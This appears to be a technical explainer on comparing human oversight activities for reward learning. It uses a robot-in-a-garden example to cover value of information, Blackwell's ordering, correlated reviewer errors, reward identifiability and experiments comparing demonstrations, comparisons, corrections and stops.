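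VOI(E) = Σ_e P(e) · [ max_π Σ_θ P(θ | e) · V(π; θ) ] − max_π Σ_θ P(θ) · V(π; θ)

Without an answer, crossing the flower bed has an expected reward of −4, so the robot takes the road and gets 0. If the answer is "shortcut", the expected reward for crossing rises to 0.991 × 2 − 0.009 × 10 ≈ 1.89, and the robot crosses. If the answer is "round", it takes the road and still gets 0. The answer "shortcut" has probability 0.369, so the value of the question is 0.369 × 1.89 ≈ 0.70.

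An answer that is certain to be correct would be worth 1, because half the time it would let the robot collect the +2. No other evidence about the owner's wishes could be worth more. The lecture notes for *ECE 307*, an engineering course at the University of Illinois, use the term "clairvoyant" for a source that is always correct.

The owner's noisy answer carries half as many bits as the clairvoyant's but has 70% of the value. This is because it leaves the robot in doubt mostly after "round", when the worst mistake is to miss a gain of 2, and hardly at all after "shortcut", when a mistake would lose 10.

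### Why free evidence cannot hurt

The value of information is never negative for an agent that has a correct model of the human and loses no reward by gathering the evidence. Let π₀ be the policy that looks best now. The agent can always ignore the answer and follow π₀, and its expected reward is then the same as before asking, because the posteriors average back to the prior. At the flower bed, 0.369 × 0.99 + 0.631 × 0.21 = 0.50. If an answer makes another policy look better, the agent can switch and expect more reward than from π₀. So asking can't lower the agent's expected reward, and raises it only if at least one answer would change what the agent does.

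The QuantEcon lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* makes the same argument more generally. Someone with better evidence can always imitate someone with worse evidence. Information gain can't be negative either, because of the same averaging of posteriors and because entropy is concave.

Both conditions matter because a question may take more of the owner's time than its answer is worth, and if the robot has the wrong model of her, its posteriors will be wrong and the evidence can make its decisions worse.

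### Where bits and value come apart

Suppose the robot also ties a ribbon round the parcel. The owner likes one of four colours, each equally likely, and the right colour is worth 0.2. The robot expects ¼ × 0.2 = 0.05 if it guesses, and gets 0.2 if she tells it the colour.

| Question, answered with certainty | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Do you mind if I cross the flower bed? | 1 bit | 1 |
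| Which colour do you like? | 2 bits | 0.15 |

A robot that picks the question that yields the most bits of information asks about ribbon, then goes around the flower bed because it still doesn't know whether it may cross. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the hypotheses, so a reward difference of 12 counts no more than a difference of 0.2.

The two measures are special cases of a more general one. According to QuantEcon, the statistician Morris DeGroot showed in 1962 that entropy is one of many possible measures of uncertainty. Any concave function of the agent's probabilities can be used, which means any function whose average over the posteriors can't exceed its value at the prior. The worth of the evidence is then the expected fall in that function. One such function is the agent's expected regret if it had to act at once. At the flower bed, this regret is 1 before the question,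 because the robot goes round and half the time misses a gain of 2. After the question, it averages 0.30, a fall of 0.70, which is again the value of information.

Like information gain, value of information measures a reduction in uncertainty, but it weights each uncertainty by how much it could worsen a decision. Its drawback is that it requires a particular decision, whereas a designer who doesn't know what the robot will have to do next year can still measure information gain in bits. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, notes that statisticians don't generally agree on what counts as a valid measure of information, and proposes a minimal set of requirements.

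### Blackwell's ordering

A designer would not have to choose between measures if one oversight activity were better than another for every possible decision. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, worked out when this happens.

Two oversight activities are easy to compare when one gives the robot a degraded copy of what the other gives. Suppose the robot has made a trial run over the edge of the bed. The owner inspects the tracks and gives a verdict, "fine" or "not fine", that is right 95% of the time under either hypothesis. A careless messenger carries her verdict to the robot and reverses it at random 5 times in 18, so the verdict the robot receives is right 70% of the time (0.95 × 13/18 + 0.05 × 5/18 = 0.70). A robot that heard the owner directly could reverse her verdict at random at the same rate, so it can do at least as well as one that relies on the messenger, whatever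 the decision. Economists call the messenger's report a garbling of the owner's verdict.

Blackwell proved that a degraded copy of a source of evidence is never better than the original for any decision. He also proved the converse, that if one source is at least as good as another for every decision, the second must be a degraded copy of the first. He proved the converse for two hypotheses in 1951 and in general in 1953. QuantEcon adds a third equivalent condition, that the better source reduces every one of DeGroot's measures of uncertainty by at least as much as the other source does.

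Blackwell's test for comparing two oversight activities is quick when there are two hypotheses and each activity has two possible answers. With even prior odds, each answer leads to a posterior probability for the first hypothesis. One activity is at least as useful as the other for every decision exactly when its lower posterior is at least as low and its higher posterior is at least as high.

| Activity | Lower posterior | Higher posterior |
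|---|---|---|
| Asking which route she prefers | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| A verdict that is right 95% of the time | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A verdict that is right 70% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Asking about the route and the 95% verdict are both better than the 70% verdict, but which of the two is better depends on the decision. Suppose the robot uses the same evidence to decide whether to cross the clover, the flower bed and the seedlings. Crossing any of them saves time worth 2 if the owner doesn't mind. If she does mind, the loss is 1 for the clover, 10 for the flower bed and 50 for the seedlings.

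| Where the robot may cross | Value of asking about the route | Value of the 95% verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clover | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Flower bed | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Seedlings | 0.56 | 0 |

With no evidence, the robot would cross the clover, so it needs a convincing reason not to, and the verdict "not fine" is more convincing than the answer "round". It would cross the seedlings only if it were more than 96% sure that the owner doesn't mind. The answer "shortcut" makes it 99% sure, but the verdict never makes it more than 95% sure, so the verdict can't change what it does there. The verdict carries 0.71 bits and the question about the route only 0.50, but these figures don't help predict the last row.

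Blackwell's criterion can't rank most pairs of activities, and the problem gets worse with more hypotheses. Suppose the owner minds a lot, minds a little or doesn't mind, with equal probability. In one activity, she answers "stay off" always in the first case, half the time in the second and never in the third. In another, her answer is almost random, and the probabilities of "stay off" are 0.52, 0.50 and 0.49. Although the first answer looks like excellent evidence, it leaves the probability that she minds a little at exactly one third, whatever she says. The second moves that probability by a fraction of a percentage point, so it's more useful for a decision that depends only on whether she minds a little. Blackwell's criterion therefore doesn't rank the first above the second. It ranks the first above another yes-or-no answer only if that answer's probability of "stay off" in the middle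 case is exactly halfway between the other two, so the slightest deviation leaves the pair unranked.

Counting bits under many different priors doesn't solve the problem. A channel is a source of evidence described by the probability of each signal given the truth. One channel can carry more bits than another under every prior and still be worse for some decision. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) shows that this can happen even when the channel with fewer bits comes from merging some of the other channel's inputs, which seems as though it could only destroy information.

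Oversight activities can be ranked in some useful cases. Suppose that 5% of a robot's logged trips crossed wet grass and 20% drew a complaint. A supervisor wants to know whether wet grass and complaints are unrelated or occur together at some known rate. She can sample from trips on wet grass, trips on dry ground, trips with complaints or trips without. Blackwell studied the general form of this problem and found that sampling from the rarest group, here the trips on wet grass, is better than sampling from any of the others for every decision that depends on the answer.

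Others have loosened Blackwell's ordering so that it ranks more pairs of evidence sources. *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen, 2025) proposes two rankings that compare sources for decisions between two actions, or for collections of such decisions. Both are also easier to check than Blackwell's.

### Quick and careful review

A supervisor with an hour to spend can inspect a few pieces of behaviour closely or glance at many. The simplest version of this choice is a yes-or-no question at even odds. If a label is right with probability a under either hypothesis, its information gain is

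1 + a · log₂ a + (1 − a) · log₂ (1 − a)

A quick label with 70% accuracy provides 0.12 bits, and a careful one with 95% accuracy provides 0.71, so one careful label seems to be worth about six quick ones.

This sum overstates what the quick labels can do. Suppose six people each glance at the tracks and their errors are independent. Each "fine" multiplies the odds that the owner doesn't mind by 0.7 / 0.3 = 7/3, and each "not fine" divides them by the same amount, so the labels' combined effect depends only on how many of the six are "fine".

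| Split among six labels | Probability of this split, in either direction | Posterior of the majority's view | Entropy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 0 | 0.118 | 0.994 | 0.05 bits |
| 5 to 1 | 0.313 | 0.967 | 0.21 bits |
| 4 to 2 | 0.384 | 0.845 | 0.62 bits |
| 3 to 3 | 0.185 | 0.5 | 1 bit |

The average entropy left is about 0.50 bits, so the six labels together carry about 0.50 bits. This is less than 0.71 because the labels overlap. If the first four people have all said "fine", the robot can already guess what the fifth will say, so it learns less from the fifth answer. Matching the careful label takes about eleven independent glances.

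These labels have a different value for the robot's decision about whether to cross the flower bed. Crossing is worthwhile only if the robot is at least 83% sure that the owner doesn't mind.

| Evidence | Information gain | Value at the flower bed |
|---|---|---|
| One quick label | 0.12 bits | 0 |
| Two independent quick labels | 0.22 bits | 0.04 |
| Six independent quick labels | 0.50 bits | 0.39 |
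| Asking which route she prefers | 0.50 bits | 0.70 |
| One careful label | 0.71 bits | 0.70 |

One quick label is worth nothing here because it makes the robot at most 70% sure. Two that agree make it 84.5% sure, which is just enough to cross the threshold. A supervisor who valued each label separately would therefore never give the first one. QuantEcon describes a similar general result from Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz in 1984. They found that small amounts of information are often worth almost nothing, so demand for information can jump from zero to a positive amount as its price falls.

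The careful label isn't better for every decision, though. If six quick labels all agree, the robot is more than 99% sure, and a single careful label can't make it that sure. For the seedlings, six quick labels are worth 0.15 and the careful label 0. Blackwell proved that replacing each of several independent pieces of evidence with a better one gives a better collection. Six careful labels are therefore better than six quick ones, but the proof doesn't determine whether six quick labels are better than one careful one.

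*Weighted Garbling* (2024) offers a looser comparison for such cases. It ranks one source above another exactly when the first is guaranteed to be worth at least some fixed fraction of the second in every decision. Six independent quick labels rank above one careful label. Starting from even odds, they are worth at least 53% as much in any decision that depends on the question, and 56% as much at the flower bed. The reverse ranking fails because the careful label is worth nothing on the seedlings. Asking about the route and the careful label still can't be ranked, because each is worthless for some decision in which the other is useful.

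All of this assumes independent errors. Now suppose the six people look through the same window and a hedge hides part of the bed. In four cases out of five, the visible part gives the right impression, and each person then reports correctly with probability 5/6. In the fifth, it is misleading, and each person is right with probability only 1/6. Each label is still right 70% of the time, since 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.70. But the six labels together now carry only 0.25 bits, about half as much as before.

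Adding more people barely helps. Their labels are noisy reports of the view from the window, which is accurate only 80% of the time, so no number of labels can carry more than 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. Even if a thousand people all say "fine", the robot should be at most 80% sure, and it needs to be 83% sure to cross the flower bed, so asking them has zero value. If the robot wrongly treated the six labels as independent, it would be 99% sure after a unanimous "fine" and would cross, losing 0.4 on average.

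When a supervisor chooses between quick and careful review, the errors that reviewers share matter more than the number of reviewers. A second person's quick look can correct mistakes caused by haste or distraction, but only a different kind of review can correct mistakes about something a quick look can't reveal. An inspection on foot might be wrong as often as many quick looks combined and still be worth adding to them, because it fails in different cases.

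### Information about the best action

Measuring information in bits can also mislead by including facts about the reward that don't affect what the robot should do. Suppose there is a one-half probability that the owner doesn't mind the robot crossing the flower bed, a one-quarter probability that crossing carries a penalty of 10, and a one-quarter probability that it carries a penalty of 100. The robot's entropy is 1.5 bits. Only 1 bit of this is about which route is better, because the robot should go round whether the penalty is 10 or 100. Learning the size of the penalty would give it another half a bit, which has no value for choosing a route at the flower bed.

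An alternative is to measure information about the best action, A*, instead of information about θ. This measure is useful in the theory of bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions and sees an outcome each time. One standard method, Thompson sampling, draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and takes the action that is best under it. Russo and Van Roy's *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) gives upper bounds on this method's regret that grow with the entropy of A*, so uncertainty unrelated to the best action doesn't raise them.

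Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, extend this to a learner with an expert beside it. The expert knows the true hypothesis and always takes the best action. The learner sees the outcomes that the expert gets but not the actions that led to them. If the learner updates on a set of expert outcomes D before it starts, its expected regret over T rounds is at most

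C · √( T · [ H(A*) − I(A*; D) ] )

where C is a constant that depends on the problem. The expert's data reduce the entropy under the square root by exactly the amount of information they carry about the best action. Because of the square root, data that remove three quarters of the entropy halve the limit. This is an upper limit on regret, though, so it doesn't fix how much regret the learner will actually have.

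An expert's data can also be worth nothing. Suppose the robot sees only that the owner came home pleased, and she would have been equally pleased whichever route was best. The robot then can't tell from her mood which route she took. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call such cases symmetric worlds, where the best action depends on which hypothesis is true but its outcomes are the same under every hypothesis.

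They tested learners on simulated problems with 500 hypotheses and 50 actions:

- In symmetric worlds, starting with expert data didn't reduce regret at all. A learner that updated only on the expert's outcomes never improved.
- In worlds where the outcomes differed at random between hypotheses, a learner that started with 2,000 expert outcomes had almost no regret from the beginning.
- In worlds where the true best action always gave one particular outcome, five expert outcomes were enough to bring regret to zero.

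Jarne Ornia and colleagues also let a learner choose, in each round, whether to update on its own outcome or the expert's. It chose whichever it expected to be more informative about the best action. In symmetric worlds, it learned only from its own outcomes. In the randomly differing worlds, its regret per round after 2,000 rounds was 12% and 8% lower than that of learners restricted to a single source. When the best action was easy to recognize, its regret after 500 rounds was 99% lower than that of ordinary Thompson sampling.

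Unlike a robot learning only from oversight, these learners receive a reward signal from their own actions. Their problems also have no states and few enough hypotheses for exact updates. Evidence from oversight is still useful to the extent that it separates hypotheses that call for different actions. But counting bits about the best action still doesn't account for the stakes. The robot's best overall plan includes the right ribbon, so the question about colour still provides 2 bits.

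Information about the best action is also specific to the task. If the road closes tomorrow, the robot must either cross the flower bed or leave the parcel in the rain, which lowers the reward by 20. If it knows only that the owner minds crossing, it can't tell which is better. It needs to know whether crossing lowers the reward by 10 or 100, the half a bit of information that had no value while the road was open.

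## What each oversight activity can and cannot reveal

Information gain and value of information measure what the robot can expect from the owner's next answer. But if two reward functions would lead the owner to give exactly the same feedback of a certain kind, the robot can't tell them apart from that feedback, however much it gets. Statisticians call such a reward partially identifiable. How much this matters depends on what the robot will use the reward for.

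### Rewards that look the same

The simplest case is a change of scale. Doubling every reward changes neither the owner's ranking of the routes nor the robot's best policy, so comparing raw numbers is a poor test of whether two reward functions agree. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* notes that two functions can be arbitrarily far apart numerically and still give the same preferences between all policies, or be arbitrarily close and give opposite preferences. For example, a crossing worth +0.01 and one worth −0.01 have almost the same reward, but they lead the robot to take different routes.

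A less obvious change moves reward around within a trajectory. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replace the reward for each step from s to s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. The robot gains the discounted potential of a state when it enters and loses the undiscounted potential when it leaves. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the owner minds the crossing, so driving from the gate onto the flower bed has a reward of −10 and every other step has a reward of 0. Suppose also that the flower bed has a potential of 20 and every other place has a potential of 0.

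| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gate to flower bed | −10 | −10 + 0.9 × 20 = +8 |
| Flower bed to door | 0 | 0 − 20 = −20 |
| Whole crossing, discounted | −10 | 8 + 0.9 × (−20) = −10 |
| Whole trip by road | 0 | 0 |

The shaped function gives the robot a reward of 8 for driving onto the flowers, which looks absurd, but the whole crossing is still worth −10. For any potentials, shaping preserves the differences in total reward between trajectories from the same start, as long as the state where the trip ends has a potential of 0. Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so each total changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state.

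Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that neither this kind of shaping nor multiplying by a positive number changes which policy is best. They also proved that no other addition to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. Designers use shaping to give a learning agent hints, such as its distance from the goal. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs to hints that were not differences of potentials. In the garden, rewarding the robot with 8 for driving onto the flowers, with no penalty for leaving, would make it drive back and forth over the bed.

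A demonstration can't expose shaping. The owner chooses each action according to its Q-value, the total reward that follows from it, and shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same Φ(s), so her choice probabilities stay the same. A stop can't expose shaping either if halting means staying put for good, because the futures with and without the stop both begin in the robot's current state. A comparison of short clips can expose it. If both clips end after the robot's first step, an owner with the original reward prefers the road (0) to the flowers (−10), while an owner with the shaped reward prefers the flowers (+8) to the road (0).

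Shaping is harmless only if the robot discounts the future as the owner does. With a discount factor of 0.3, the robot would value the crossing at −10 under the original reward function but at 8 − 0.3 × 20 = +2 under the shaped one, and would drive over the flowers. A single discount factor may not fit the owner. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study agents whose weight on future rewards doesn't shrink by a constant factor at each step, and conclude that inferring a reward from behaviour can fail to characterise these agents' preferences adequately.

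### How mistakes reveal sizes

Suppose the owner minds the crossing, but the robot doesn't know whether it is worth −2 or −10. If she never makes a mistake, she answers "round" every time in both cases, and a thousand answers reveal no more than one. Now suppose she makes mistakes according to the choice formula with β = 0.5. She then answers "shortcut" 27% of the time if the crossing is worth −2, and only 0.7% of the time if it is worth −10. With enough independent answers, the robot can work backwards from the share p of "shortcut" answers to the size of the difference:

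R(shortcut) − R(round) = (1/β) · log( p / (1 − p) )

A share of 0.269 gives 2 × log(0.368) = −2. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) concludes that unlimited noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than unlimited faultless ones. Faultless comparisons reveal only the order of the options, while the rate of mistakes in noisy ones also reveals how far apart the options are.

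This works only if the owner's mistakes follow the formula exactly. An owner who presses the wrong key 5% of the time, whatever the stakes, reveals the order of the rewards but nothing about their sizes. The robot also has to know β, because the formula contains only the product of β and the reward. An owner with twice the rewards and half the β would give the same answers. Large differences take a long time to measure because the owner rarely makes mistakes about them. A crossing worth −10 produces about seven "shortcut" answers in a thousand, and one worth −12 produces two or three.

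Faultless comparisons can still reveal the relative sizes of rewards if the environment offers suitable trajectories. Suppose crossing the clover is worth −1. If the owner prefers nine trips across the clover to one across the flowers, and one across the flowers to eleven across the clover, then (ignoring discounting) crossing the flowers is worth between −9 and −11. Skalse and colleagues show that in some environments, faultless comparisons of clips leave only the reward's overall scale undetermined, while in others they can leave open any change that keeps single steps in the same order and a reward of zero at zero.

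Gambles are another way to learn relative sizes from someone who makes no mistakes. Suppose the owner is indifferent between crossing the clover for sure and a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of crossing the flowers and a nine-in-ten chance of taking the road. Then crossing the flowers is ten times as bad as crossing the clover.

A robot needs these sizes when its actions have uncertain results. Suppose it must choose between crossing the clover, worth −1, and taking an icy path from which it slides onto the flowers one time in five. If the flowers are worth −10, the path averages −2 and the robot should cross the clover. If they are worth −3, the path averages −0.6 and is the better choice. The flowers are worse than the clover in both cases, so the robot can't work out the better route from the owner's ranking of the outcomes alone.

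### Ranking sources by what they leave open

Skalse and colleagues put all of this into one framework. Let f(R) be everything that unlimited data of one kind would show if R were the true reward function. For demonstrations, f(R) is the expert's policy. For faultless comparisons, it is an ordering of trajectories. A source f is no more ambiguous than a source g, written f ≤ g, if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all reward functions R₁ and R₂

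The relation f ≤ g means that g can't separate any two reward functions that f can't separate. The same definition applies to the robot's task if we let h(R) be what the designer wants to compute from the reward R, such as the best policy. Data from f are enough for the task exactly when f ≤ h, because every reward function consistent with the data then gives the same h(R).

In the table below, a clip is any part of a trajectory and a full run is a whole trajectory from a starting state. The noisy sources follow the choice formula with a known β.

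| Unlimited evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips | Rewards for steps that are impossible |
| Exact numerical scores for full runs | Shaping with a potential of zero at every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of full runs | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Faultless choices between gambles on full runs | The same kind of shaping, and the scale |
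| Faultless comparisons of full runs | The same kind of shaping, the scale, and possibly more |
| Demonstrations by a noisy expert | Any shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible results |
| Demonstrations by a faultless expert | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the states she visits |

Every source below the first row also cannot determine the rewards for steps the robot can never reach. The noisy expert reveals more than the faultless one because how often she takes a slightly worse action depends on how much worse it is. Noisy comparisons reveal more than faultless ones for the same reason.

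For a robot that stays in one environment, most of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues find that nearly all the sources in their framework are enough to find a best policy, including noisy comparisons, exact scores and both kinds of demonstration. The exception is faultless comparisons, which fail in cases like the icy path. A designer who only wants good behaviour in a known environment therefore has little reason to compare activities by the ambiguity they leave, and can instead compare how quickly they narrow down the possible rewards.

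Like Blackwell's ordering, this one leaves some pairs of sources unranked. Skalse and colleagues prove that two unranked sources together always leave less ambiguity about the reward than either alone. For example, demonstrations by a noisy expert determine the reward's scale but not its shaping, while faultless comparisons of clips generally do the reverse. A robot with both can use each source to rule out reward functions that the other leaves open.

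The ambiguity becomes more dangerous when the environment changes. On the icy path, one reward function might give −10 if the robot slides and 0 if it doesn't. A second might give +38 if it slides and −12 if it doesn't. Both average −2 when the robot slides one time in five (0.2 × 38 − 0.8 × 12 = −2), so an expert with either function demonstrates the same behaviour. After a hard frost, the robot slides half the time. The path now averages −5 under the first function and +13 under the second, so a robot that learned the second would seek out the ice.

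Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen for any action whose results have different probabilities in the new environment. The demonstrations put no limit on the average reward that the learned function might assign to that action there. The result applies only when the reward depends on where an action leads, not just on the state and the action. It also doesn't apply to every activity, since comparing a recording in which the robot slid with one in which it didn't would expose the second function.

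### The feasible reward region

All of this concerns unlimited data, and Skalse and colleagues leave the question of how much a limited amount reveals to future work. Larian, Lin and colleagues study both cases in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights w, and that the human makes no mistakes. Write Φ(ξ) for the discounted feature totals of a trajectory ξ (a different use of the symbol from the potentials above). Each piece of feedback then becomes one or more constraints of the form

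w · ( Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻) ) ≥ 0

where ξ⁺ is the preferred trajectory and ξ⁻ the rejected one.

The weight vectors that satisfy every constraint form the feasible reward region. The constraints don't determine the weights' scale, so Larian and colleagues keep only vectors of length at most 1 and measure ambiguity by the volume of the remaining region. If the robot starts with all vectors of length at most 1 equally likely, each halving of the volume is one bit of information.

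Suppose the garden has two features, crossing the clover and crossing the flowers. The true weights point in the direction (−1, −10), the road is worth 0, and no trip includes more than one crossing. With two features, the ball is a disc. If the owner reveals that both crossings are worse than the road, a quarter of the disc remains. If she also reveals that the flowers are worse than the clover, an eighth remains.

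In one version of the garden, the robot always starts at the gate and can choose the clover, the flowers or the road. In a second version, it sometimes starts at the gate, where it can choose the clover or the road, and sometimes at the shed, where it can choose the flowers or the road.

| Share of the disc left by unlimited feedback | One starting state | Two starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 25% | 25% |
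| Stops | 25% | 25% |
| Corrections | 12.5% | 25% |
| Comparisons | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Only some of the activities can reveal whether a person dislikes crossing the clover more than crossing the flowers. A demonstrator who makes no mistakes always takes the road, so her demonstrations never show which crossing she dislikes more. Someone correcting the robot can move it from the flowers to the clover, but only if both routes start in the same place. Someone comparing recordings can judge any two routes, even if they start in different places.

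Larian and colleagues state the general results as three propositions. With unlimited feedback in one environment, the region left by comparisons lies strictly inside the region left by

- demonstrations (Proposition 1)
- corrections (Proposition 2)
- emergency stops (Proposition 3)

and has a smaller volume than each of them.

Half of each proposition follows almost directly from the definitions. Comparisons may pair any two trajectories, including every pair that the other activities can present, so they can't leave more ambiguity than those activities do. To show that comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity, Larian and colleagues assume in their appendix that at least one comparison has an answer that the other activity doesn't already imply.

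This assumption requires something different in each case. Proposition 1 needs two inferior trajectories whose order the demonstrations don't settle, and they can share a starting state, as the clover and flower routes do in the first garden. Proposition 2 needs trajectories with different starting states. Larian and colleagues let corrections cover every pair of trajectories with the same start, so in an environment with only one starting state, corrections and comparisons provide the same constraints and neither has an advantage. For Proposition 3, they show that a stop constrains only the weights of features on the robot's own trajectory. But stops on many trajectories could together cover all the features, so the strict difference again depends on the assumption.

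A smaller region isn't always more useful. In the garden with two starting states, comparisons provide one more bit than the other activities, but the road is best from either start, whichever crossing is worse. Similarly, in Skalse and colleagues' framework, noisy comparisons of full runs from different starts reveal the difference in potential between those starts, which never affects the best policy.

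### When the owner answers only a few questions

The ranking of feedback types changes when feedback is limited. Larian and colleagues repeatedly drew five random pieces of feedback of each type in a small grid with two features. Demonstrations left the smallest feasible region, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. With unlimited feedback in the same grid, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

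Demonstrations reveal more at first because each contains many choices. At every state the expert passes through, her action is evidence against each alternative, whereas a comparison, a correction or a stop provides one constraint. But demonstrations never rank two inferior trajectories, so they eventually stop adding information, while comparisons continue to rule out more of the remaining reward functions.

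Larian and colleagues also measured the volume with budgets from 1 to 20 pieces of feedback, averaging over 100 random draws for each setting. One demonstration was enough to leave only a very small region. With 15 to 20 pieces of feedback, comparisons came close to demonstrations but didn't overtake them, so the reversal happens at some budget larger than those they tested. Corrections and stops levelled off while the region was still much larger, because repeated feedback kept cutting it in similar directions.

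These budgets count a demonstration as one query, the same as a single button press. Demonstrating a task usually takes a person longer than choosing between two recordings, so measuring the budget in minutes could change the point where comparisons catch up. The draws were also random, and the robot would need fewer comparisons if it chose them to split the remaining region.

### Ambiguity that only another environment resolves

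Suppose the robot learns in a garden with clover but no flowers. The options in every comparison there differ in the amount of clover but not in flowers, so no number of answers from the owner will reveal anything about the weight on flowers.

Larian and colleagues state this precisely in Theorem 1. Each environment has a set of directions that can be built by adding and scaling the differences Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻) between trajectories possible there. If a second environment has a difference outside the first environment's set, then some wrong weight vector agrees with all possible faultless feedback from the first environment but violates a constraint from the second.

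The proof constructs the wrong weights. In the garden, write the weights as (clover, flowers), with the true weights at (−1, −10).

1. Find a direction u that is at right angles to every feature difference in the first environment. With only clover there, u = (0, 1) works.
2. Add a multiple of u to the true weights. Feedback in the first environment depends only on the weight on clover, so none of it changes.
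3. Pick a constraint in the second environment that does depend on u. Here it is that the road is better than the flowers, which holds by a margin of 10.
4. Make the multiple larger than this margin. With a multiple of 12, the weights become (−1, +2).

A robot with these weights agrees with the owner about everything in the first garden but drives over the flowers in the second. The lava example in inverse reward design illustrates the same problem.

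Environments can also differ in less extreme ways. Larian and colleagues sampled 200 layouts of a six-cell grid in which each cell had one of two features. For each layout, they computed the region of reward weights consistent with all optimal demonstrations. Some layouts left a thin wedge and others a much larger region. A thin wedge requires constraints in more than one direction, which is enough to cover every direction when there are only two features, so the theorem's condition fails for a robot taught in such a layout. Some ambiguity still remains, because an inequality limits a weight without fixing its value. In one pair of layouts, every reward function consistent with the demonstrations in the first was also consistent with those in the second, but not the other way round. A robot taught only in the second could therefore fail in the first.

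### Choosing environments and feedback together

Larian and colleagues turn this into a method for teaching a robot across many environments, called hierarchical set cover optimal teaching (HSCOT). The teacher knows the true reward and begins by listing every distinct constraint that feedback in the training environments could produce. She then repeatedly picks the environment that can provide the most constraints not yet covered, until the chosen environments can provide them all. Next, she picks pieces of feedback from those environments in the same greedy way. The robot fits a single reward function to the chosen feedback with a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, so it doesn't keep a posterior.

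They tested it in two simulated domains, each with 50 environments that shared a true reward but had different layouts:

- GridWorld consists of 6 × 6 grids with randomly drawn features.
- LavaMiniGrid has a goal and lava. The weights are −1 for distance to the goal, −8 for being on lava, −2 for being next to it and −0.05 for each step.

In each domain, Larian and colleagues held out ten of the 50 environments and measured the robot's regret there after teaching it in the others. The baseline used the same number of pieces of feedback but drew them at random across the training environments. The researchers repeated the procedure with 10 random seeds, generating new environments each time.

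HSCOT produced zero regret on the held-out GridWorld environments with every type of feedback, and close to zero in LavaMiniGrid. Random teaching produced more regret in both domains. HSCOT also covered every constraint in every setting, while random teaching covered only a small fraction. HSCOT still produced close to zero regret in both domains when demonstrations were combined with a second type of feedback.

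The average number of environments that each method used was:

| Feedback | GridWorld, HSCOT | GridWorld, random | LavaMiniGrid, HSCOT | LavaMiniGrid, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Random teaching used slightly more environments than HSCOT and still taught the robot less, so spreading feedback over more environments isn't enough. Larian and colleagues take the results as evidence that choosing environments well is critical. But the experiment doesn't isolate that choice, because HSCOT also chose the individual pieces of feedback, while random teaching chose neither. Testing a teacher that picked good environments but drew feedback at random within them would have separated the two effects.

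HSCOT also has advantages that a real supervisor would lack. The teacher knows the exact reward weights and can compute every constraint in advance, the environments are deterministic, and the feedback contains no mistakes. Even so, HSCOT had a mean regret of 0.188 with stops across all 50 LavaMiniGrid environments, compared with zero for each of the other three feedback types.

However, stops led to lower regret than comparisons in LavaMiniGrid when teaching was random, the reverse of what Proposition 3 might suggest. Larian and colleagues explain that the stops were concentrated at moments when the robot was about to enter lava. Two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so most comparisons revealed nothing about the largest weight in the reward. The proposition holds for a supervisor who eventually compares everything, but a supervisor who can judge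 only a few randomly chosen cases may do better with an activity that focuses on the worst mistakes, even if it reveals little else.

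## Experiments that compare oversight activities

With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave fewer possible rewards than demonstrations do, but real supervisors have limited time. Several research groups have tested which activity works best when feedback is limited. Most of them use simulated people, and they count feedback in different units, so a ranking from one study may not hold in another.

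### A robot that chooses between demonstrations and comparisons

Jeon and colleagues tested a robot that could ask for either a demonstration or a comparison at each step. They built eight grid worlds of 25 × 25 coloured cells, in which the reward was a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values along the robot's path. The robot could ask questions about ten start-goal pairs in each of four worlds. They used the other four worlds to test what it had learned.

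One version of the robot could ask only for demonstrations, another only for comparisons, and another for both. Each version asked ten questions, and Jeon and colleagues averaged the results over 50 true reward functions. A program answered the questions without mistakes, so each answer ruled out every candidate reward function that disagreed with it.

Demonstrations removed a lot of uncertainty at first and then levelled off. Comparisons removed it more slowly but removed more of it in the end. The robot that could ask for both had fewer candidate rewards left than the one with demonstrations alone, and lower average and maximum regret in the test worlds. It also needed fewer questions than the robot with comparisons alone. Demonstrations were the better choice early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning.

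The robot learns faster at first from demonstrations because each one contains many choices, as in Larian and colleagues' experiments. A comparison has only two possible answers, so ten comparisons aren't guaranteed to rule out more than 1,023 of every 1,024 candidate rewards.

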